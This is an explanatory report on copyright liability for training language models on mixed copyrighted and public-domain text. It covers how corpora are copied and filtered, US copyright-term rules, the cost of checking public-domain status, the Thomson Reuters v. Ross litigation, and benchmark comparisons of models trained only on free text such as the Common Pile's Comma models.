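# Copyright liability for training AI models on mixed copyrighted and public-domain text, and the case for leniency

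## What a mixed training corpus is and where copyright enters

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its developer trains it by running it on a training corpus, a very large collection of existing text, and adjusting it until its predictions are good. Most large corpora mix copyrighted texts, some of which anyone may reuse on conditions set by their owners, with texts that no copyright covers. Often the texts are not reliably labeled by kind.

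Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their work, and assembling a corpus requires copying. *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper for state legislators from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, counts more than 50 lawsuits by authors, artists and publishers under way by December 2025. The first question in these suits is whether developers needed permission. If they did, the next questions are what they owe for a collection of perhaps billions of documents that nobody fully sorted, and whether the ordinary rules give a sensible answer.

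The Pile, a public dataset from 2020 used to train several language models, illustrates the mixture. It combines 22 sources, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes in part. They include Wikipedia, whose text usually carries a licence that lets anyone reuse it if they credit the authors and share adaptations on the same terms; PubMed Central, an archive of nearly five million biomedical articles; and Books3, which held 196,640 full-length books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers tend to describe all such material as "publicly available". That phrase does not imply the owner's consent, and the Office warns that it may mean only that a text is somewhere on the internet.

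### How developers build a corpus

To train a model on a recent novel, a developer first has to obtain the text. Much of the raw text used in training comes from crawlers, programs that visit web pages and save them. Many developers skip the crawling and download the archive of Common Crawl, an organisation that has been saving web pages for well over a decade. Scraped collections made up 82 percent, by weight, of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Other text comes from ready-made databases, such as Wikipedia's backup of its whole site, or from publishers under licence. Some developers have also used shadow libraries, websites that distribute books without authorisation. All of these routes put a file on the developer's disk, which is the developer's first copy. If an intermediary such as Common Crawl did the crawling, it had already made its own copy.

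Next, a program extracts the running text from the code and menus of a web page, or from the formatted chapters of an e-book, and writes it to a new file, which creates a second copy. Developers usually clean the text around this point, deleting "next" buttons and counts of likes. The cleaning can also delete the author's name and the copyright notice, which best identifies a text's owner but has little training value. The Pile stripped copyright information from its article abstracts, and Meta told a court that removing it along with other repetitive text was standard industry practice. Some of the labelling problem therefore comes from the developers' own processing.

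Deduplication and filtering come next, in an order that varies. Deduplication programs compare documents and drop near matches, partly because a model is more likely to memorise a text that appears many times in its training data. Filters remove spam, explicit material and whatever the developer scores as low quality. The developer saves the remaining documents in a new set of files, which makes a third copy of our novel if it is among them. If the novel has been removed, it never influences the model, but the developer has still copied it at least once.

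Developers then combine the surviving collections, rarely in their natural proportions. They often "up-sample" a source they value, such as Wikipedia, so that its documents appear several times in the final mix. Books account for more of the data than their number suggests. In 2022, researchers at Google trained a model on more than two billion documents. Four million of these were books, fewer than one in 500, but they made up roughly a fifth of the dataset by size.

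Tokenising turns the text into numbers. A program splits each sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. According to leaked figures that the California committees cite, GPT-4 trained on roughly ten trillion words, which became 13 trillion tokens. The tokenised file is also a copy, because anyone with the vocabulary can generally convert it back into the author's sentences.

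During training, computers repeatedly load a batch of tokens, have the model predict each next token, measure the error, and slightly adjust the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output. Loading each batch into memory makes one more copy, though a short-lived one. Whether the finished weights are also a copy is disputed. Google told the U.S. Copyright Office that no copy of the training data is present in the model, while the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' trade group, pointed to models that reproduce passages nearly word for word.

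Saying that a model was "trained" on a text can also leave unclear who copied it. Apple trained one family of models first on bulk web text and, in later stages, on a mixture that included licensed material. Meta published the weights of its Llama 3 models, and Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models. A company that starts from someone else's weights may never have had a copy of the novel. A claim about a model's "training" therefore has to be broken down before anyone can tell which company copied which text, and at what stage.

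### What copyright covers

In the United States, copyright now arises automatically when an author fixes an original work in a lasting form, such as on paper or on a disk. The author need not apply for it or print a notice. Owners generally have to register a work before they sue over it, but a developer can infer very little from a missing registration. A forum post has the same basic protection as a bestseller. For recent works by a named author, the term is the author's life plus seventy years, so nearly everything that people have written on the web is still within that term. Copyright includes several exclusive rights, and the most important for a corpus is the right of reproduction, which is the right to make copies or let others make them. A copy can infringe this right even if it never leaves a company's servers.

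Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying ideas, facts, systems or methods of operation, as *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) explains for staff and researchers at MIT. One of its examples shows why this distinction is hard to apply to machine learning. Materials scientists at MIT identified about 12,000 papers that gave the conditions for making metal oxides, and used a neural network to extract those conditions. Nobody owns the fact that an oxide forms at a certain temperature, but to extract it the software has to copy a paragraph that somebody does own. Much of the argument over language models is similar. Developers say they want the patterns in the text, which nobody owns. Rightsholders answer that developers get those patterns by copying whole works, and that good writing is a large part of what makes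 the works worth copying.

Texts in a mixed training corpus fall into four kinds. Public-domain texts have no copyright because it expired, the owner failed to renew it under older rules, or it never existed, as with the opinions of federal judges. Openly licensed texts have an owner who has given everyone permission in advance, subject to conditions. Breaking those conditions can leave the user with no licence. Orphan works are or may be under copyright, but nobody can identify or find the owner, so a developer who wants to pay for a licence can't. A technical manual from a publisher that dissolved decades ago might be one. Everything else is ordinary protected text, including a great deal that anyone can read for free. For example, MIT requires its students' theses to be publicly available, and Schneider and colleagues report that thesis authors have asked the university's libraries about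 the use of theses for training without consent or pay.

A single page can contain both copyrighted and public-domain text. Westlaw, the legal database, displays judges' opinions beneath short editorial summaries of the points of law. Its owner, Thomson Reuters, claims copyright in the summaries and disclaims it in the opinions, as Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. A single copyright label for the whole page would therefore be wrong about part of it.

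A person can also copy a protected work lawfully without the owner's permission, if the copying is fair use. Congress listed four factors for courts to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value.

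Courts weigh the four fair use factors together, so a user can lose on one factor and still win the case. The answer can also differ between texts in a mixed corpus, since a news report and a poem differ on the second factor and may differ considerably on the fourth.

When copying infringes, an American copyright owner who qualifies can ask for statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The court then awards a sum for each infringed work, regardless of its length, within a range set by Congress. A developer who copied a few hundred thousand protected books can therefore face a very large claim even if no author can show a lost sale. The total depends heavily on how many of the texts are protected and who owns them.

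### Lawful use and leniency

People who want the law to "go easy" on AI developers may mean either of two positions, which are often confused.

The first is that the developers did nothing unlawful. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defend training as fair use because the models "learn" from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers reply that training is unlicensed copying that yields competing products. The statute provides that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", so a developer that wins on this ground owes nothing for that use, and the ruling is not an act of leniency. The same is true for text in the public domain, and for openly licensed text if the developer kept to the licence conditions.

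Leniency, by contrast, assumes that the developer infringed, or may have, and reduces the consequences, for example by lowering the sum owed per work or the total owed by a developer who made an honest mistake about a text's copyright status. The owner keeps her right, so she may still collect something, and she can object to later copying unless the lenient rule covers that too. Unlike a defender of fair use, an advocate of leniency has to explain why someone who broke a rule should pay less than the rule provides, and why the person whose work was copied should bear the difference.

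People use "leniency" for both positions in public debate, and it is not always clear from arguments in court which one is meant. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that in September 2026 the US government told the judge in the OpenAI litigation that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad infringement liability. The government was supporting a fair-use defence, which is the first position, but out of context its argument could easily be mistaken for a plea to spare an industry.

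Some factual claims can support both a fair-use defence and a plea for leniency. The law professor Sag (2026), a non-party in the same litigation, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. He uses this claim to support fair use, arguing that training harms no licensing market that copyright owners are entitled to control. Someone pleading for leniency could use the same claim to reduce blame, on the grounds that the developer should have paid but had no workable way to do it. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, contends in its own brief that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. If that is correct, it weakens both arguments but doesn't necessarily defeat either. A fair-use defence can still succeed when some licences exist if the court finds the use sufficiently different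 in purpose, and a plea for leniency might still succeed for orphan works, because there is no one to sell a licence.

A developer can be liable for how it acquired books even if training on them was lawful. In 2025 a federal judge found that Anthropic's training on books was lawful but that the company had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. On that view, Anthropic needs no leniency for the training, so any case for leniency has to concern the downloads.

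### The position in December 2026

American courts have not settled the matter. Two California district judges considered generative models in 2025: one gave the split decision on Anthropic, and the other ruled for Meta on a record with no evidence of market harm, as PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) notes. In the only federal appeals ruling, the Third Circuit held in September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw summaries to train a rival search tool was not fair use, although Judge Montgomery-Reeves noted that the tool "was not a generative AI", and lawyers expect litigants to test how far the reasoning reaches, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of more than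 482,000 books, and that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Two major motions remain undecided. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, and the judge heard argument on fair use in October but has not ruled, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). In New York, Judge Sidney Stein has accepted 56 outside briefs in the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties finished their own briefing in November, and the court has yet to schedule a hearing, as the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) explains.

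## Establishing which texts are protected

A developer is not liable for copying a text that no copyright covers, so assessing liability for a mixed corpus starts with identifying the protected texts. For a single American book, a careful person can usually determine whether it is protected from its publication date and a search of old government records. Almost all web pages are protected, but it is often very hard to find out who owns the text or what the owner allows.

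### The American rules in 2026

Congress has changed the copyright term several times, and whether an older work is still protected depends on what its owner did under the rules of the time. The most important rules concerned notice and renewal. Until March 1989, owners generally had to print a copyright notice on published copies, with a name and usually a year. For works published before 1964, they also had to renew the copyright with the Copyright Office in its 28th year. A great many owners missed one of these steps and usually lost the copyright as a result.

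The following steps determine a text's copyright status in the United States in 2026. Each step applies only if the earlier ones have not settled that status.

1. Find out who wrote it. If a federal officer or employee wrote the text as part of their official duties, it has no American copyright. Statutes and judges' opinions have none either, including those of the states. A contractor's report on a government website may well be protected.
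2. Find out whether anyone has published it. Copyright in an unpublished letter or diary lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. A chart from Truman State University shows that in 2025 this freed the papers of authors who died before 1955, so the line for 2026 is 1956. If the author is anonymous or an employer owns the text, the term is 120 years from creation, which frees anything written before 1906. There is one trap. If a text from before 1978 first appeared in print between 1978 and 2002, its copyright lasts at least until the end of 2047. A Civil War diary that a university press first published in 1990 is therefore still protected.
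3. If publication came before 1931, the copyright has expired, as Russell (2026), in *Welcome to 1930!*, explains. The line moves forward by a year every January.
4. If the text first appeared abroad, a missing notice or renewal may not matter. In 1996 the United States restored the copyrights of many foreign works that had lost protection on those grounds. Cornell University's *Copyright Term and the Public Domain* (2018) gives the main conditions: the work was still protected in its home country on 1 January 1996, and no American edition came out within 30 days of the foreign one. A restored work from before 1978 gets 95 years from publication.
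5. If the text first appeared in the United States from 1931 through 1963, look for a notice and then for a renewal. If either is missing, the text is in the public domain. If both are there, the copyright lasts 95 years from publication.
6. If it appeared from 1964 through 1977, look only for the notice, because Congress later made renewal automatic for these works. With a notice, the copyright again lasts 95 years, so none of them will expire before the end of 2059.
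7. If it appeared in 1978 or later, assume that it is protected. The term is the author's life plus 70 years, or, for anonymous and employer-owned works, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first. A missing notice could still forfeit the copyright until March 1989, but Gasaway, in *When U.S. Works Pass Into the Public Domain*, notes that owners had five years to correct the omission. Since then the notice has been optional.

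A program could handle some of these steps, such as checking whether a text was published before 1931, which requires only a reliable date. Other steps require someone to look at the title page of a particular copy or show that a record does not exist.

### How the answer changes across borders

Most of Europe counts the copyright term from the author's death, regardless of notices or renewals. An American developer can freely copy a novel first published in London in 1928, because it came out before 1931, but if the author died in 1965, the novel stays in copyright in Britain through 2035. A novel first published in London in 1935 by an author who died in 1955 entered the public domain in Britain on 1 January 2026, but it is protected in the United States through 2030 if it meets the conditions for restoration.

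Copyright in official documents also varies by country. Britain, Canada and Australia claim copyright in much of what their governments publish. HathiTrust, a digital library run by a partnership of research libraries, had to review such documents one at a time before opening them to the public. *Crown Copyright Project Concludes with 69K Reviews* reports that reviewers cleared more than 53,000 of 69,070 items, mostly from the 1930s to the 1970s. Reports by American federal employees would have needed no such review for use in the United States.

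Courts generally apply the law of the country where the copying happened. A developer that assembles a corpus in Virginia and copies it to a data centre in Dublin may therefore need to check each novel's copyright status under both US and Irish law.

### Four worked examples

The copyright in an American novel published in 1950 with a proper copyright notice, for example, came up for renewal in its 28th year, around 1978. According to The Online Books Page's *Copyright Registration and Renewal Records*, the Copyright Office's online system holds only some renewals of 1950 copyrights, so the search has to cover the older printed catalogue too. If the owner renewed, the novel is protected through 2045; otherwise it has been in the public domain since its first term ended in 1978.

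The New York Public Library's count, described below, found renewals for about 28 percent of the books registered in 1950, so before any search the odds favour the public domain. But that is an average over all books, and the publisher of a novel still selling in 1978 had a reason to renew. A search under "books" can also miss relevant entries. The Online Books Page's *Copyright registrations for 1963* advises also checking the periodicals category if part of a book first ran in a magazine, and the artwork category for illustrations.

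The next case is a 2015 edition of a 1925 novel, with a new introduction by a scholar. The "© 2015" on the copyright page covers only what the new edition added, such as the introduction and notes, so the novel itself remains in the public domain. A developer that adds the whole e-book to a corpus therefore copies both public-domain and protected text. A program that relies on the copyright page would wrongly mark the novel as protected, while one that relies on the novel's original date would wrongly clear the introduction. New translations need the same care, since the English text of a 2015 translation of an 1880 Russian novel is a 2015 work.

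A web page with no licence statement is the simplest of the four. If a hobbyist posted an article about beekeeping in 2019 and wrote nothing about copyright, the article is still protected, because copyright is automatic. A developer can conclude from the missing statement only that the author has granted no express permission. The exceptions are pages with nothing original on them, such as a bare list of temperatures, and pages that reproduce a free text, such as a federal report.

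An encyclopedia page under an open licence might quote three paragraphs from a newspaper article. A developer that keeps to the licence's conditions may copy the contributors' own sentences, but the contributors don't own the quoted paragraphs and can't license them. They probably relied on fair use to quote them. That judgment depended on the contributors' own purpose, so a developer would need its own justification for copying the quotation. If a contributor had instead pasted in the entire article and put the open licence on it, the page would carry the same label, but this would be licence laundering, which means reposting a protected work under a licence that the poster had no right to grant.

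### What checking costs for books

Libraries have run this procedure at scale, and their experience is the best evidence of how much work it takes. HathiTrust began in 2008 with American books published from 1923 to 1963, whose copyright status depended on renewal. Ithaka S+R's *Finding the Public Domain* describes how two trained reviewers independently examined each volume. They compared the scan with its catalogue record, read the front matter, looked up dates and renewals, and followed a fixed decision tree. If they disagreed about the volume's status or the reason for it, an expert decided.

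By February 2016 the project's reviewers had made 330,369 determinations for American books. They found 53.6 percent to be in the public domain and 16.6 percent in copyright. The other 29.8 percent remained undetermined, partly because reviewers chose to set complicated books aside rather than spend time on long investigations. One common complication was the "insert", such as a photograph or a reprinted passage that might have its own copyright. The project left out serials and anthologies because they have too many layers of rights.

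The undetermined share is a reason not to expect a clean sort. Trained people set aside three in ten of these books, even though all of them had title pages, were in English, and came from one country and a limited span of years. A developer that treats the undetermined books as public domain will copy some protected ones, and the cost will depend on the rules for damages. If it leaves them all out, it loses many books that it could have used without paying.

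The New York Public Library had the government's printed catalogues of book registrations from 1923 to 1964 converted into searchable data so that they could be compared with the renewal records. The library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) gives rough totals of 642,000 registrations and 162,000 renewals, or 25 percent. Earlier estimates from samples had ranged from 7 to 33 percent. If the library is right, owners let some 480,000 book copyrights lapse.

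That total is uncertain, partly because the library estimated the number of unrenewed books for 1953 to 1963. From 1953 the catalogues mixed books with pamphlets and periodicals, so the library assumed that owners had renewed 27 percent of books, the average for the preceding years. Those eleven years supply more than two-fifths of the registrations in the total. For 1923 to 1952, when the library did count, the renewal rate was 24 percent, close to the assumed rate, but it ranged from about 17 percent for books registered in 1928 to 35 percent for 1942. The library also describes unrenewed books as only "probably" free of copyright, because they may contain older protected material or have been published abroad first.

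HathiTrust's results are consistent with this. Excluding undetermined volumes, about 76 percent of its American books were in the public domain, compared with the library's estimate that 75 percent went unrenewed. The figures aren't fully independent, since both projects relied on the same renewal records. A missing or misspelled entry could lead both to wrongly count a book as public domain.

By June 2022, HathiTrust's reviewers had reviewed more than a million items, using over 83,000 hours of staff time donated by member libraries. That is about five minutes per item, not counting central staff and software. At this pace, reviewing the four million books in Google's 2022 training corpus would take around 330,000 hours, or about 165 people working full time for a year. The real number would probably be lower, because a program can mark every recent book as protected without human review.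 But full-time reviewers might work more slowly, since HathiTrust found that people who doubled their hours did not double their output, and settled on six to ten hours a week as ideal. Even so, a large developer could afford to sort its books.

Checking all two billion documents in that corpus by hand at the same pace would take more than 80,000 people a year. Software can't simply replace them, even for books. The California Digital Library points out that the copyright status of foreign books often depends on when the author died, and that catalogue records seldom include the date. Most web pages have no catalogue record.

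### Why the web has no registry

The library could count lapsed copyrights only because American law once required owners to file publicly for a second term of copyright. A missing entry was therefore evidence that the work was out of copyright. Congress has since removed that requirement, so a missing entry is now very weak evidence, and few people register a blog post or a product review.

No other record fills the gap. Internet domain records identify, at best, who runs a site, and a newspaper's site may hold agency stories, freelance columns and readers' comments, each with a different owner. Site owners can instruct crawlers to avoid certain pages, but those instructions don't identify who wrote the text. Open licences come closest to a usable label because some include machine-readable code. However, whoever posts the page attaches the licence, and nobody checks that they had the right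 to. HathiTrust's reviewers had a date, a publisher and usually an author to work from. A crawler may save a page without any of these, or cleaning software may delete them afterwards.

Even where people have tried to record licences, the records have been poor. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre and Robert Mahari, audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly of the kind that developers use in the later stages of training. The group traced each dataset back to its creators and compared the licence it found with the one on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70 percent of the time, and the error rate was above 50 percent. Records for ordinary web text are presumably worse, because the creators of these curated datasets had at least thought about licensing. The hosting sites may have improved since 2023.

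The group's 2024 follow-up covered nearly 4,000 datasets of text, speech and video. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, yet more than 80 percent of their content came from sources that restricted commercial use. As with the quoted newspaper article, but on a much larger scale, the people who assembled the datasets put generous terms on material that often came with stricter ones. A developer that relied on a dataset's licence would often have been misled, and one that wanted to use only free text would have to trace the original sources.

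What a developer can claim not to have known therefore depends partly on the text's age. It is often unclear whether an American book from 1950 is protected. There is usually very little doubt about a page written in 2019, though the developer may not know who owns it or on what terms it can be used.

### The sorting in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

In the dispute over Westlaw, a judge has now separated protected from unprotected text by hand, the fullest example of a court doing so for AI training data. Westlaw's editorial summaries, known as headnotes, each link to the passage of the opinion they come from. According to Montgomery-Reeves, who wrote the appeals ruling, the editors who write headnotes aim for no more than 800 characters and generally follow the court's own language.

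Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. It already had about ten million opinions but lacked examples of questions matched with good and bad answers. It asked to license Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from LegalEase. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. Ross closed its platform the next year, blaming the cost of the suit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training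 Lawsuit* (2026).

Ross's training data came from a supplier, in documents that looked like original legal memos and carried no Westlaw label. To find out whether a memo held protected text, someone had to compare it with both the headnote and the opinion. If the memo's question followed the opinion's wording, the drafter might have taken it from a free source. If it followed the headnote where the headnote differed from the opinion, the drafter had almost certainly copied the headnote.

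The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, illustrated the test with an invented example because the real material is under seal. In the example, the Supreme Court says that an original work is one the author created independently, "as opposed to copied from other works", and that has at least a little creativity. The headnote omits the quoted phrase and shortens the rest to one plain sentence. The memo's question is the same sentence with "Does" added at the start and a question mark at the end.

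The dispute initially covered 21,787 headnotes. Thomson Reuters asked for a ruling without trial on two batches, one of 5,367 and one of 2,830. In February 2025, Judge Bibas left the larger batch for a jury. Thomson Reuters had argued that Ross conceded the point by leaving those headnotes off a list of near-verbatim quotations from opinions, but the judge replied that this did not show whether the memos had copied them. The evidence was stronger for the smaller batch because Ross's own expert had reported that the memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. The judge still compared all 2,830 one by one. He found that the copying of 2,243 headnotes (79 percent) was so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree, and he left the rest for trial.

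Nearly five years into the lawsuit, the court had settled whether copying took place for about a tenth of the disputed headnotes. Even for those 2,243, it left open whether some of the copyrights had expired. The parties disagreed about whether valid registrations still covered 554 of the headnotes that Ross's expert had put in this category. Few owners of web text could document their claims as well as Thomson Reuters, a large publisher with registrations going back to 1981 that was suing over its own database.

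The judge also changed his mind about whether the headnotes were protected. In 2023 he thought their originality depended on how much they overlapped with the opinions, and he left that question to a jury. By 2025 he had decided that every headnote was original, even one that quoted the opinion word for word, because the editor had chosen which words to quote. He compared the editor to a sculptor, who makes a protected work by cutting away at a block of marble that nobody owns. But he declined to find infringement of the verbatim headnotes without a trial, because when a headnote and an opinion are identical, comparing their wording can't show which one the drafter copied.

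In the September 2026 ruling that rejected Ross's fair-use defence, the Third Circuit also agreed that the headnotes are original enough for copyright because they "possess a creative spark". On appeal, Ross no longer denied that the headnotes were copied, but argued that a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's holding cannot be protected. The judges seem to have found copyrightability easier to decide than fair use. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the oral argument on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

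The main objection to the originality ruling rests on a doctrine called merger. When there are only a few sensible ways to express an idea, the expression merges with it and loses protection, because otherwise the first person to write the idea down would in effect own it. The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that had backed Ross, said in the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court "gets merger wrong". A group of legal-technology companies had made the same point to the court in *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). The argument has some force, because an editor who has to state a rule of law accurately, briefly and mostly in the court's own words has little room for invention, and a more inventive headnote would often be worse.

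Thomson Reuters answers that writing a headnote involves creative choices about wording and context, as Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports. Judge Bibas had rejected the merger defence on similar grounds, reasoning that a point of law can be put in many ways. His selection of the 2,243 headnotes gives him some support, because he kept only those whose wording clearly departed from the opinion's. Each point therefore has at least two versions, the court's and the editor's. But two is not many, and merger can apply even when there is more than one way to express an idea. The objection is stronger for headnotes that track the opinion closely, because protecting them comes closest to protecting the law itself. Bibas refused to find infringement of those headnotes without a trial.

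Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. For now, a developer whose corpus includes court opinions has to treat a publisher's summaries of them as protected, even when the summaries add little to what the court wrote.

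## Training only on free text and what it costs

A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by training only on free text, meaning text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. In evidence to a House of Lords committee, dated December 2023 and reported in the press the next month, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright covers almost everything people write, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that training on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might make "an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs.

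Read literally, the statement is almost trivially true, since even openly licensed text such as Wikipedia is copyrighted. But the lawsuits concern texts whose owners have given no permission. OpenAI compared its own practice with training on century-old books and left out the option of also using openly licensed text. The narrower claim that needs testing is that nobody can build a capable model without unlicensed text, meaning copyrighted text the developer has no permission to use.

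### Assembling the Common Pile

The most careful test so far is the Common Pile, a public corpus released in June 2025 as a successor to the Pile. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. The paper has 27 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits. EleutherAI, one of the groups involved, said in its announcement, also titled *The Common Pile v0.1*, that curating the corpus took two years.

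The team accepted text that was in the public domain or under a licence that lets everyone use, modify and share it for any purpose. Wikipedia's licence and the common open-source software licences qualify, but Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not. Software code makes up 63 percent of the raw collection and American patents another 13 percent. The rest includes research papers, court opinions, British parliamentary debates, old books, textbooks and wikis. Cleaning, deduplication and quality filters then cut the total to 1.8 terabytes, mostly by discarding code.

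To guard against licence laundering, the team used a source only when it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. It therefore rejected some well-known collections, including research papers labelled by OpenAlex, a large open catalogue, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts. To replace YouTube Commons, it hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own original speech under an open licence, and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. It dropped wikis that looked like collections of song lyrics or transcripts. It kept an open-access book only if the opening or closing pages contained a licence statement from a hand-compiled list.

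Ordinary web pages were harder to check. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots of the web for Creative Commons markers, but a marker may apply only to a single photograph on a page of otherwise unlicensed writing. So people checked the 1,000 sites that supplied the most text and kept only the 537 where the licence covered all the text. Kandpal and colleagues say they found no reliable way to automate this check. Site owners write things like "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to an open licence, and many display the licence as an image, which text-processing software misses.

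This takes much less work than HathiTrust's book-by-book review because one decision about a site or channel can cover thousands of documents, but that also makes it less accurate. It also yields little web text, with Common Crawl pages making up only about 3 percent of the corpus after filtering.

### How the models compare

The team used the corpus to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion weights, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. At the team's ratio of roughly four bytes to a token, the filtered corpus holds only about 460 billion tokens, so both models trained on much of it repeatedly. The first made six passes over the sources the team considered best. For the second, the team ran the same mixture twice, which meant up to 16 passes over some sources.

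Kandpal and colleagues compared Comma with models of similar size that other developers had trained on the same number of tokens, but with unlicensed text. They ran every model on eleven standard tests, two of which measure coding. The averages below are percentages. The team reported the first column of scores, and the other two are calculated from its published results.

| Model | Training tokens | All 11 tests | Nine non-coding tests | Two coding tests |
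|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| Llama 1 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 23.9 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 | 30.3 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 42.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 | 81.0 |

Comma is competitive with its rivals overall because of its results on coding, where free text is plentiful. On the other nine tests, the smaller-budget Comma is about a point behind four of its five rivals, and the larger-budget Comma is a point and a half behind Llama 2.

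The averages also leave out large differences between tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic and professional subjects, Comma 1T scored 42 percent and Llama 1 scored 35. On HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, Comma scored 63 percent and Llama 76. Kandpal and colleagues cite research finding that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. People who write such pages seldom add an open licence. Free text may therefore lack hobbyists' articles on subjects such as beekeeping more than it lacks bestselling novels. That matters because hobbyists are harder for a developer to find and pay than a novel's publisher.

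The same team ran a more tightly controlled experiment, training small models with 1.7 billion weights on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora and keeping everything else almost identical. FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, gave the best average score, 43.7 percent. The Common Pile's training mixture gave 40.8, the original Pile 39.6, and three earlier collections of mostly free text between 36 and 38. The gap of about three points between FineWeb and the Common Pile is probably the best available estimate of how much training only on free text lowers scores at this size. It may be slightly too high, since the Common Pile mixture contained a lot of code and none of the tests measured coding. The original Pile scored lower than both even though it included the pirated novels and other books in Books3, so careful selection can matter more than access to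 protected books.

None of the models that Comma matched was near the frontier, even when new. Llama 1 7B was the smallest of its family and scored 35 percent on MMLU. GPT-4, which OpenAI released within weeks of it in 2023, scored about 86 percent by OpenAI's own account. By 2025 even a model of Comma's size, Qwen3 8B, could do far better than Comma. But Qwen3 8B was trained on 18 times as much text as the larger Comma model, so the gap between them is only weak evidence that copyrighted text made the difference.

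The gap between Comma and the leading models has since grown. Comma's coding tests involved short programs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has already replaced, succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person about 12 hours. No public result suggests that Comma could do similar tasks.

Mozilla estimates that the best "open" models now trail closed ones by only about four months, but these models are not evidence that free text is enough. "Open" usually means that anyone can download the weights. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none published its data recipe in the detail that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Even when the training data is published, the text in it may not be free. Faisal (2026), in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, reports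 that a European consortium released a model and its ten trillion tokens of training data in December 2026 under a permissive software licence. That licence doesn't change the terms of the documents in the data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes another such model, built largely on published datasets of crawled web pages.

### Other free collections

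Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built *Common Corpus*, the largest of the free collections, at almost exactly two trillion tokens. It contains public-domain and openly licensed text in many languages, including government records, digitised newspapers and books, research papers and code. They relied on major libraries' statements about what was in the public domain, and where they couldn't, they checked authors' lifetimes and dates of creation themselves. But they also found papers through OpenAlex and used YouTube Commons, so some of the collection's size comes from trusting labels that Kandpal and colleagues had rejected as unreliable.

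Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on the corpus and judged them comparable to others of their size. That is fair for grammar, where their model with 1.2 billion weights scored 79.7 percent and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 79.9. But on two reasoning tests where guessing would give 50 percent, their model scored 53 and 54, while Gemma scored 59 on both. The team acknowledges that the corpus is currently only large enough for small models.

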